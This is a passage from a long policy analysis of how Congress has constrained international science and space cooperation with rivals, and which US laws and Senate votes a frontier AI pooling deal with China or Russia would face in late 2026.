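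The dispute returned as costs rose. The government first estimated the American share at about $1.1 billion, but later estimates were several times higher. Alexander, by then chairman of the Senate subcommittee that funds the Energy Department, changed his mind and, in the spending bills for 2016 and 2017, proposed ending the contribution. The House insisted on keeping it, and the project survived with less money than requested.

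### The space station and the ban on paying Russia

The House came closer to cancelling the space station, rejecting an amendment to do so by 216 votes to 215 on 23 June 1993. Opponents mainly thought the station was too expensive. Bill Clinton then brought Russia into the project, partly to give Russian rocket engineers an alternative to working for countries such as Iran. A year later the House rejected a similar amendment by 278 to 155. A cheaper design explains some of the change, but Russia's participation also gave members who cared about foreign policy a reason to vote for the station.

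Congress then tried to use the project to stop Russian organisations from helping Iran with missiles and nuclear technology. In 2000 it passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act without a vote against it in either chamber. Section 6 banned American payments to Russia connected with the International Space Station unless the president determined that Russia was taking steps to prevent such help.

The ban had little effect on NASA while the space shuttle could carry astronauts and Russia owed NASA flights under an earlier agreement. But Russia's obligation was due to end in 2006, and in 2004 Bush announced that the shuttle would retire in 2010. Once it did, only Russia's Soyuz could take Americans to the station, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* explains. Without a change in the law, American astronauts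 would have had no way to reach a station the United States had helped to build.

In 2005 Congress amended the law to allow space station purchases from Russia until 1 January 2012. In return, Henry Hyde and Tom Lantos, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House's foreign affairs panel, added Syria to the countries covered by the sanctions, according to Arms Control Today. The president never made the certification that Congress had demanded. Congress later extended the exemption to 2016 and then to 2020, and NASA bought about 70 Soyuz seats for an average of roughly $55 million each.

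In 2000 Congress thought Russia needed American money, but by 2005 NASA needed Russian transport more, so the payments ban failed. A condition on a joint project is easiest to enforce while each partner can still do the other's job itself.

### INTELSAT

Congress took the lead on satellites. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* declared a policy of building a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" before there was any agreement for Congress to review. The act created a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States. The act's main opponents in the Senate were liberals who objected to giving a private company the benefit of taxpayer-funded technology. They filibustered until the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, the Senate's first successful cloture vote since 1927.

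COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964. That August the United States and other governments set up a consortium, later called INTELSAT, whose members owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid. COMSAT held the American share, which began at about 61%. Because investors and telephone companies supplied the money, that share did not depend on a yearly appropriation from Congress.

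The arrangement lasted until 2001, when INTELSAT became a private company. Congress had pressed for the change in a 2000 law to increase competition in the satellite business. INTELSAT offers only limited lessons about cooperating with a rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out and organised its own network with its allies. American firms also built most of the early satellites, so the United States kept its lead in the technology while sharing its use.

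### The Wolf Amendment

NASA can work with Russia but has been largely unable to work with China since 2011. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, put the restriction in a spending law that year because of Chinese espionage and human rights abuses. Congress has renewed it every year since.

The 2026 version is section 526 of the law that also contains the Arms Trade Treaty condition. It bars NASA and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, from using their funds to plan or carry out any bilateral programme with China or a Chinese-owned company. They may go ahead if a later law specifically authorises the activity. Otherwise they must consult the FBI and certify to Congress, at least 30 days before the activity, that it carries no risk of passing on technology or data with security or economic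 value and will not knowingly involve officials directly implicated in human rights violations.

NASA has used this exception for limited exchanges. In 2019 it shared observations of a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon, and in 2023 it let scientists with NASA grants apply to study Moon samples brought back by a Chinese probe. A joint spacecraft is very unlikely to meet the test because its engineers would have to exchange valuable technology. The restriction covers only bilateral work, so NASA can still attend international meetings where China takes part.

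China approved its space station in 2010, the year before the first restriction. The Wolf Amendment can therefore at most have closed off an alternative, although critics say it pushed China to build the station.

The science office tested the condition almost at once by taking part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington in May 2011. The Justice Department defended the office's participation by arguing that Congress could not use the budget to control who conducts the president's diplomacy. The GAO concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks, and Congress then cut the office's budget for the next year by about a third. The Justice Department's argument is stronger for talks than for a joint project, because a project needs a much larger appropriation than a meeting does.

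The House passed the package containing the 2026 version of the Wolf Amendment by 397 votes to 28, according to The Lobby's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The package became law on 23 January and covered the year to 30 September 2026. Members were voting on the budgets of several departments, so the margin is a poor measure of support for the amendment. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for 2027 in May by 32 votes to 28. When Congress is late with a new budget, its stopgap laws normally carry over the old conditions. A separate bill, the *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, would put a similar ban in a law of its own and extend it to the National Space Council, which advises the president.

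Some members also want stricter enforcement. In 2026 a congressional inquiry questioned NASA's funding of an American researcher. The Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding ‘bilateral collaboration’ with CCP* reports that the researcher had also held a post at a Chinese centre on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

### The science agreement with China

The 1979 science agreement between the United States and China has no budget line that Congress could remove. Agencies make their own arrangements under it and pay for them from their own funds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) counts about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. The president's science office runs the American side, so the Wolf Amendment appears to require a certification whenever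 that office wants to hold a bilateral meeting under the agreement.

The largest dispute over technology concerned the Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year programme started in 2009 that involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, laboratories and companies. American and Chinese officials praised it, but some American companies complained that it gave away basic inventions and helped China's electric car industry. In 2017 American patent officials linked more than 400 Chinese patents to projects under the science agreement that had brought the United States no commercial benefit. That figure covers China's gains but not anything American scientists learned from the same projects.

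Congress has mostly asked for information. A 2002 law required reports every two years on how the agreement helped China's economy and armed forces, but Congress repealed the requirement in 2016. In 2023 members of both chambers proposed requiring the State Department to give 30 days' notice before renewing the agreement. The House passed a version on 9 September 2024 that cut the period to 15 days. The *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024* (2024) would have required the full text, any side letters and an assessment of the risks. It would not have given Congress a vote, and the Senate never passed it.

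The agreement had already lapsed on 27 August. The Biden administration renewed it on 13 December, five weeks before Donald Trump took office, and Republicans complained that it should have left the decision to him, according to Reuters' *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China; Republicans cry foul* (2024). The new text limits the agreement to basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, according to McKenzie (2024). Artificial intelligence is on the government's list of such technologies, so a frontier AI project could not use this agreement.

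The renewal runs until 2029, and neither government had ended it by mid-2026. In May, *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, described the agreement as narrower but continuing. The House Oversight Committee (2026) began investigating in April whether anyone was tracking the sub-agreements. The State Department replied that it had a system, but that each agency decided which arrangements were significant enough to report. In June the committee asked the GAO to examine every arrangement since 1979.

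In May 2026, other members introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which would bar researchers from using federal funds to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and people, even on a co-authored paper. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), published in the Chinese government newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked the bill as harmful to science. The funding ban would restrict cooperation far more than the notice bill, because the ban would apply whether or not the science agreement stayed in force.

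### The partner, the cost or the technology

| Project | Rival involved | Main objection in Congress | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Russia, China | Cost, and the risk to domestic research | United States left in 1998 and returned; Congress cut the 2008 contribution and later restored funding |
| Space station | Russia | Cost in 1993; Russian help for Iran in 2000 | Survived; Congress lifted the payments ban when NASA needed Soyuz |
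| INTELSAT | None at the start | Private ownership, later weak competition | Lasted until privatisation in 2001 |
| NASA's work with China | China | The partner, and the loss of technology | Almost no bilateral work since 2011 |
| Science agreement | China | The partner, and the loss of technology | Renewed in 2024 for basic research only |

Congress has paid for ITER, which shares its results with China, while stopping NASA from planning a mission with China. Fusion was decades from commercial use when Congress approved the project, while rockets and satellites have obvious military uses. ITER's seven members each supply most of their share as parts built at home, so much of the American money goes to American companies and laboratories. Congress also set its terms for ITER in 2005, when relations with China were better. Each of these differences favored ITER, so comparing the two cases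 cannot show which one mattered most.

Objections to cost have been easier to meet than objections to a partner. ITER's members made the reactor cheaper, and Congress could restore part of a contribution the following year. NASA could not meet Wolf's objection to the Chinese government by redesigning a project. Congress eased its restrictions on Russia in 2005 because the United States needed the Soyuz, but the country has never depended on China for anything comparable in space.

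Refusing to pay also damages some projects more than others. ITER continued without the United States after 1998 because the remaining members could afford a smaller reactor, but a project with only two members would probably stop. A rival might therefore insist on a penalty for leaving. ITER's members cannot withdraw in the first ten years, and a member that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost. Those terms did not stop Congress from cutting the 2008 U.S. contribution two months after they took effect.

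Private funding can avoid the yearly vote on spending, as it did with COMSAT. If American companies paid the American share of a joint AI project, Congress would have no federal contribution to cut, though the companies might still need export licences. Congress could, however, forbid officials to spend time or money on the project, as it has done with NASA and China. Members could put that ban in a spending bill, and the president would have to veto the whole bill to stop it.

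## Which US laws would a deal to pool frontier AI run into?

A frontier AI pooling deal would bring together activities that American law regulates separately. One part might send chips abroad, another might let foreign researchers use a trained model, and a third might oblige private laboratories to admit inspectors. Whatever form the agreement took, the president would need legal authority to carry out each part. For a deal with China or Russia, the position in early December 2026, before any of the chip bills in Congress had become law, was roughly this:

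| Part of the deal | Law that governs it | What the president needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Can act alone by having the Commerce Department grant licences |
| Remote use of chips | The same act, under a rule of November 2026 | Can act alone, also by licence |
| Model weights | No standing control on weights as such | Can act alone if the company that owns them agrees |
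| Staff and know-how | The same act, and immigration law | Can act alone for most transfers |
| Classified work | Executive orders, plus statutes on nuclear weapons data and on contacts with the Chinese military | Can act alone for much of it; needs a statute for the rest |
| Public money | Annual spending laws | Needs a statute every year |
| Duties on private laboratories | No general statute | Needs a statute unless the laboratories agree |
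| Limits on military AI | Section 303 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act | Needs a treaty or a statute if the limit is binding and militarily significant |

The president could let a rival have chips, computing time and expertise on his own authority, because Congress wrote the export laws mainly to let presidents restrict trade and has seldom required them to do so. He would need Congress's approval to fund a joint project, regulate the companies in it, or accept a binding limit on American military AI.

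Few parts of the deal would involve a waiting period like the one for a 123 agreement, but easing sanctions on Russia could. A 2017 law gives Congress at least 30 days to review a decision to ease certain sanctions on Russia if the decision would significantly change American policy. The Treasury went through this review in the winter of 2018–19, when it lifted sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal. The House voted 362 to 53 against the decision, but only 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the number needed, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

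### The Export Control Reform Act

Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the president. It passed the current law, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018 as part of a defence bill. The act covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, decides which destinations and customers need a licence, and grants or refuses licences. The State Department controls weapons exports under a separate law, the Arms Export Control Act.

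The 2018 act sets out aims, such as restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military strength, but mostly leaves the president to decide how to pursue them. It does require the department to refuse a licence if the export would seriously harm the American defence industry. Officials from the departments of state, defence and energy can object to an application, and the president can settle their disagreements. Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. The act has no expiry date, so Congress has no regular renewal at which to bargain over its terms.

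The rules on advanced AI chips show how much a president can change under this law. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits, and a few months later it allowed them. In December 2025 it said it would also allow the far more powerful H200 (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption that the department would refuse a licence with a review of each case.

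Under the rule published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to US customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. Khawam reports that the cap would still have let China acquire nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could check the buyers' promises once the chips were in China.

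China has not bought chips on anything like that scale. Beijing told companies to pause their orders, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling the licensed H200s. But the rule shows that a president who wanted to equip a joint data centre in China could license the chips without a vote in Congress. More powerful chips still faced a presumption of refusal, but he could have changed that with another rule.

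### Renting chips without exporting them

A rival can use chips without owning them by renting computing power in someone else's data centre. For years the bureau held that this was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 regulates the chips by their use. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo.

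The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of computing power, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts using them in this way. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and the bureau will decide each application separately.

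The bureau may have exceeded its powers. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether the 2018 act supports every part of the rule. It also points out that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities the bureau can license. That suggests the bureau thought existing law was not enough. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had still not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

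These doubts matter to a president who wants to restrict remote access. A president who wanted to share computing power could grant licences under the rule, and if a court struck it down he might not need to. The Remote Access Security Act would not stop him either, because it would give the department power to license remote access without requiring it to refuse licences. The rule also concerns exports to foreign data centres. If the partners used a data centre in the United States, the legal questions would mostly be about the people and the technology.

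### Model weights and the order to Anthropic

The Biden administration wrote the first export control on model weights in January 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought no model had yet reached, and excluded models whose developers had published the weights. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing this control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

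As a result, by December 2026 no standing rule required a licence for model weights in general, though sending them to a blacklisted company or for a forbidden military use could still need one. Weights, the part of a pooling deal that a rival could copy most easily, were therefore the part least covered by standing rules.

The government had meanwhile shown that it could act without a standing rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the government was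 worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. Just Security explained that the department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. This letter cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use export law to control who may use a model.

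The main legal dispute is whether using a model counts as an export. Under the long-standing "deemed export" doctrine, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into a model receives an answer and never sees the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the order ran into this difficulty because it targeted the models and not particular outputs. The essay also considered whether the department could have avoided the problem by putting the models on its control list, as Biden's rule had done with weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

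Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), so the legal question stayed open. It would matter little to a president who favoured pooling, since he could license the partner's researchers if the law required it. It would matter more to a successor who opposed pooling. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the suspension that day, so a new president might end foreign access to a shared model almost at once, but he could not end access to weights the partner had already copied.

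### Staff, know-how and secrets

If engineers worked side by side, the deemed export rule would require American companies to get licences before showing controlled technology to Chinese or Russian colleagues, even inside the United States. Published information and most university teaching need no licence, and much of what an AI researcher knows is not on any control list. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has also restricted Americans anywhere in the world from helping China make advanced chips. Commerce can license exceptions to these restrictions, and the State Department can issue the visas foreign engineers would need.

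The president largely controls classified information, because the classification system rests on executive orders. He can authorise officials to disclose a secret to a foreign government, including an unfriendly one. But the Atomic Energy Act's limits on sharing nuclear weapons data would still apply, and could cover a frontier model that the government had trained on such data.

The defence law Congress passed in 1999 bars the Pentagon from military exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to certain subjects, including advanced American capabilities, transfers of military technology and the release of classified information. The law allows exceptions for search and rescue and for humanitarian work. A joint project run by civilian agencies might avoid the restriction, but the Pentagon would find it hard to contribute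 its own AI research to a project with the Chinese military. To allow such a contribution, the president would have to ask Congress to change the law or argue that the exposure was not inappropriate.

### Duties on private laboratories

Private companies own the most capable American models and keep the weights as trade secrets, so the president cannot give them to another government on his own authority. He might persuade the companies to contribute, or offer them contracts. If they refused, no statute would authorise him to take the weights, just as none authorised Truman's seizure of the mills in the steel seizure case. If Congress did authorise the government to take the weights, the Fifth Amendment would probably require the government to compensate the owners.

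Export controls let the president forbid a company to share a model, as he did with Anthropic, but not force it to share one. He could not rely on the agreement itself for that power either, because under *Medellín v. Texas* even an approved treaty may need a further law before it binds anyone in the United States.

Inspection raises the same difficulty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to let international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate consented to it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying those duties to American companies until October 1998, and inspectors first visited the plants in 2000. The law lets a company refuse entry until officials obtain a warrant, because the Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches. The United States took even longer to complete its Additional Protocol with the IAEA. It signed in 1998,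 the Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009.

A pooling deal would probably need similar access to data centres, training records and staff. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have proposed a domestic version, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November 2026. The act would cover developers of the most powerful models if they had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. Independent assessors would work on site, with access to internal models and employees, and judge how well the company controlled each kind of catastrophic risk. If a company failed to correct a serious problem, Commerce could hold a hearing and then order it to act (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports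 to China*).

Such a law would make it easier for a president to assure another government that American laboratories were following agreed rules. It would not let foreign inspectors into the laboratories, and Congress would have to decide separately whether a rival's officials could see what the assessors saw.

Companies that wanted to join a project would also face existing limits on American investment in Chinese AI and advanced chips. In December 2025 Congress wrote these limits into statute, extended them to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, and gave the Treasury 450 days to carry out the changes, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). That deadline falls in March 2027. The current rules let the Treasury exempt a transaction in the national interest, so this looks like a smaller obstacle than the government's lack of power to compel companies.

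### Section 303 and the SALT I resolution

The president has least freedom when he promises to limit American forces. Section 303 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the 1961 law that established an arms control agency, forbids any action, under any statute, that would "obligate" the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant manner, unless it is done by treaty or Congress authorises it by "further affirmative legislation". Such a limit therefore needs either the votes of 67 senators or an ordinary law.

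Nixon used the second option in 1972 for the interim agreement on offensive missiles. The agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. Many senators disliked the imbalance, even though the United States led in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads. Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, proposed amending the joint resolution that approved the agreement to ask the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with lower numbers than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35, and Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September.

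The resolution is a useful precedent for an AI deal because it approved a limit on the most important weapons of the time by ordinary statute. But that limit covered only five years, and the permanent limits on missile defence went to the Senate as a treaty. The Senate's 1997 declaration in favour of treaties does not amend section 303, so a president could still ask both chambers for a law, though senators would probably object.

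Whether section 303 would apply to a limit on AI depends on what is limited. A promise to keep AI out of certain weapons would concern armaments directly, though it might not be militarily significant. In November 2024, for instance, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a non-binding statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A binding version would probably change little, because the United States already said it followed that policy.

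A limit on the size or abilities of new models is harder to classify. Lawyers for the administration could argue that a general-purpose model is not an armament, and that the government itself regulates chips and models as dual-use items. But the law's definition of arms control covers "armaments of all kinds" and the inspections that go with them. Presidents have also sent the Senate arms control treaties that limit things other than weapons. The 1972 missile defence treaty restricted radars, and the test ban would restrict explosions. The government would also find it awkward to claim that a frontier model had no military significance, because the Anthropic order cut off foreign users on national security grounds.

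I think section 303 would cover a binding limit on the models the Pentagon may use. It less clearly covers a limit on civilian laboratories, since the effect on American forces would depend on how much they relied on those laboratories. This might matter little in practice, because the president would normally need a statute to impose such a limit on private companies anyway.

A president could avoid section 303 by creating no obligation. Before the interim agreement expired in October 1977, the Carter administration announced that it would keep to the agreement's limits if the Soviet Union did the same. Moscow made a matching statement, and the administration maintained that the two statements were not an agreement. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, again without a treaty or a vote in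 Congress. Two governments could limit military AI in the same way. Either could then drop the limits without breaking a legal duty, and compliance would be harder to check than it was for missile silos, which satellites could count.

Because the section applies to action taken under a statute, the president could also claim to be acting on his constitutional authority alone. He would then be acting against the law's evident purpose, which falls in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power, but it would be hard to find anyone with standing to challenge the claim.

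### Satellites in 1998

Congress can take back the discretion it has given the president over exports, as it did with satellites. American companies began launching commercial satellites on cheap Chinese rockets in 1990. In 1996 Bill Clinton moved control of these satellite exports from the State Department, which treated the satellites as munitions, to the more permissive Commerce Department. In February that year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed just after launch. Engineers from American companies helped review the accident, and members of Congress later feared that the engineers' advice had helped China improve its missiles.

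The defence law that Clinton signed in October 1998 put commercial satellites back on the munitions list, whatever their technical features. It also required him to certify to Congress, at least 15 days before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets. Clinton opposed the satellite change but wanted the rest of the bill. The satellite restriction covered exports to every country, including allies. Congress relaxed it in January 2013 but kept a ban on satellite exports to China.

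A former congressman who voted for the 1998 law now regrets its effects. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he argued that the law gave foreign manufacturers a reason to build satellites without American parts and sell them as free of American controls. He warned that chip restrictions would have the same effect, noting that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

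The satellite comparison is fair, since European companies did market such products. His evidence on chips is weaker, because Huawei's sales grew while Washington was loosening its H200 rules and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying American chips. The Chinese government wanted its own suppliers whatever US policy was. The 1998 law also did unnecessary damage by treating allies and rivals alike, which the main chip bill of 2026 tries to avoid.

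### The chip bills of 2026

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. He presented it as giving Congress the same oversight of chips that it has of arms sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). His committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. That text, as Khawam describes it, divided advanced chips into two tiers:

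- For chips such as the H200, Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing an export to China, Russia or another listed country, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could block the licence by a joint resolution.
- Commerce would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell models. The ban would also cover any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the threshold for the lower tier, so that companies could not design products to fit just under the limit.

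The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead over China. American cloud companies that met security standards would need fewer licences to put chips in friendly countries.

The lower tier is a disapproval rule like the one for arms sales, which has never blocked a sale. If Congress instead had to approve each shipment, the president's opponents could stop the deal by doing nothing, and a project that needed new chips every year would have to win approval repeatedly. The upper tier would be stricter still, because the president would have to persuade Congress to change the law before sending any chips.

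Khawam would prefer to review the best chips case by case. He argues that a ban can outlast the reasons for it, whereas the arms sales review has survived 50 years of changing circumstances. But he accepts that the private bargaining behind that review requires a cooperative administration, and the bill's supporters were trying to restrain one that opposed their policy. A president negotiating to share AI with a rival would oppose it too, so the supporters have good reason to want a ban, at least for the chips that matter most.

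David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, agreed with a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. Khawam answers that presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated the power, and Congress can attach conditions to it or take it back. This seems right, since Congress did the same thing in the 1998 law even though the president disagreed with it.

Congress looked likely to pass a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of its annual defence bill. In 2025 the Senate had included the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of chips ahead of Chinese ones, in that year's defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. The House passed its defence bill for 2027 in July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the bill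 had no comparable chip provisions. By November the Senate's version contained the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other measures, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a way of tracking their location or inventory. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and would extend American controls to foreign companies if negotiations with their governments failed.

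In early December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, agreed to put the measures in the final defence bill. He was the last leader whose consent they needed. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, who said that the bills had changed little. The final AI OVERWATCH provision would bar sales of chips as capable as Blackwell to China and other listed countries for at least 18 months. It would also try to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using such chips in other countries. The leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

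Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president finds it hard to veto one over a single provision. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and both chambers overrode him. In 2026 he had less reason to veto it, since he had repeatedly said China should not have Blackwell chips.

If the provision became law that month, the ban would run until at least the middle of 2028. Until it ended, a president who agreed to send the best American chips to a joint project with China would need another act of Congress to do so. The chip bills would leave a larger gap around models because they concern hardware. A president could still let a company share its weights with a rival and help the rival's engineers improve them.

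## Which route could an AI pooling deal take, and would it have the votes?

A president could share some AI technology with China on his own authority, but he would need Congress for the rest of a pooling deal. The number of votes he would need depends on the form of the agreement.

### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats will control 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Republicans held 53 seats before the election. Democrats also won the House, where an early count in Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) had them at 231 of the 435 seats with some races undecided.

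The new Congress will sit until January 2029, when Donald Trump's term ends, so the table assumes a Republican president makes the deal while Democrats control both chambers.

| Route | Votes needed | Democratic senators needed if all 44 Republicans agree | Republican senators needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 23 | 11 |
| Statute, ordinary procedure | 60 senators for cloture, 218 representatives | 16 | 4 |
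| Statute, if Congress has limited debate in advance | 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president; 218 representatives | 6 | 0 |
| Executive agreement under existing powers | None | 0 | 0 |
| Non-binding commitment | None | 0 | 0 |

Neither party would vote as a bloc on sharing AI with China. Trump would need one more Democrat for each Republican who voted against a deal. If a quarter of the Republicans did so, a treaty would need 34 of the 56 Democrats.

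### A treaty

A treaty would give the other government the most formal promise available, and it would satisfy section 303, the arms control law, even if it permanently limited military AI. Senators could also attach conditions to their consent, such as barring any president from leaving the treaty without a vote in Congress.

But the president would still have to ask both chambers for money. He would also need a law admitting foreign inspectors to private laboratories, like the one Congress passed for chemical plants after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention.

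Either party alone will have enough senators to defeat a treaty. The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, who will be a Democrat from January, could also block a vote, as Jesse Helms did for two years with the test ban treaty.

Votes on earlier treaties suggest how much support a Democratic president might get after 2029 if the party still had 56 seats. A third of the Republicans who voted on New START supported it (13 of 39). The same share of 44 Republicans would be 14 or 15, for a total of at least 70 votes, enough to approve a treaty. Only 7% of Republicans supported the test ban, and that share would add just three votes. The total of 59 would be eight short of the 67 needed for a treaty and one short of the 60 needed for cloture on a statute. Both estimates assume that every Democrat votes yes. They are also optimistic because they treat a deal to share technology like a treaty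 limiting weapons.

### A statute

A single statute could cover every part of a pooling deal. Congress could use it to approve the agreement, fund the American share, give inspectors access to laboratories, authorise a limit on military AI and lift any ban on exporting the best chips. The statute could also forbid the president to withdraw without another vote in Congress.

If every Democrat were in favour, a statute would need only four Republican senators, while a treaty would need 11. A statute would also need the president's signature, and Congress cannot make an unwilling president negotiate. The votes would be harder to find if Trump wanted the deal and Democrats distrusted it. On the early House figures, Republicans would hold at most 204 seats, so he would need at least 14 Democrats there even if his whole party supported him. Democratic leaders would also control the House schedule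 and could refuse to hold a vote.

Members can usually amend a bill, and each change to the terms might require American negotiators to reopen talks with Beijing. In 1985 Congress avoided this by leaving the nuclear agreement with China unchanged and putting conditions on the exports. China then waited more than twelve years for the exports. A partner in a joint project would probably stop contributing during such a long wait.

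### An executive agreement under existing powers

Trump could make a binding agreement about things he already controls. He could promise export licences for chips below the threshold of any ban Congress passes, licences for remote computing, visas for Chinese engineers, and permission for American companies to share model weights. The companies would have to agree, and the agreement could not override the laws that restrict NASA's and the Pentagon's dealings with China.

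Opponents in Congress could stop such an agreement outright only by passing a law over the president's veto. If every Democrat voted for that law, overriding the veto would take 11 Republican senators and, based on the early House count, 59 Republican representatives.

Federal funding is an easier target for opponents, because Democrats alone will have the House majority needed to refuse it. Losing that money would hurt a project that relied on the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers much more than one that companies paid for.

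### A non-binding commitment, and what the dialogue has produced

A non-binding commitment could cover all the actions in the last section. It could also cover limits on military AI, because section 303 applies only to binding commitments. Washington and Beijing have so far used non-binding commitments to deal with AI.

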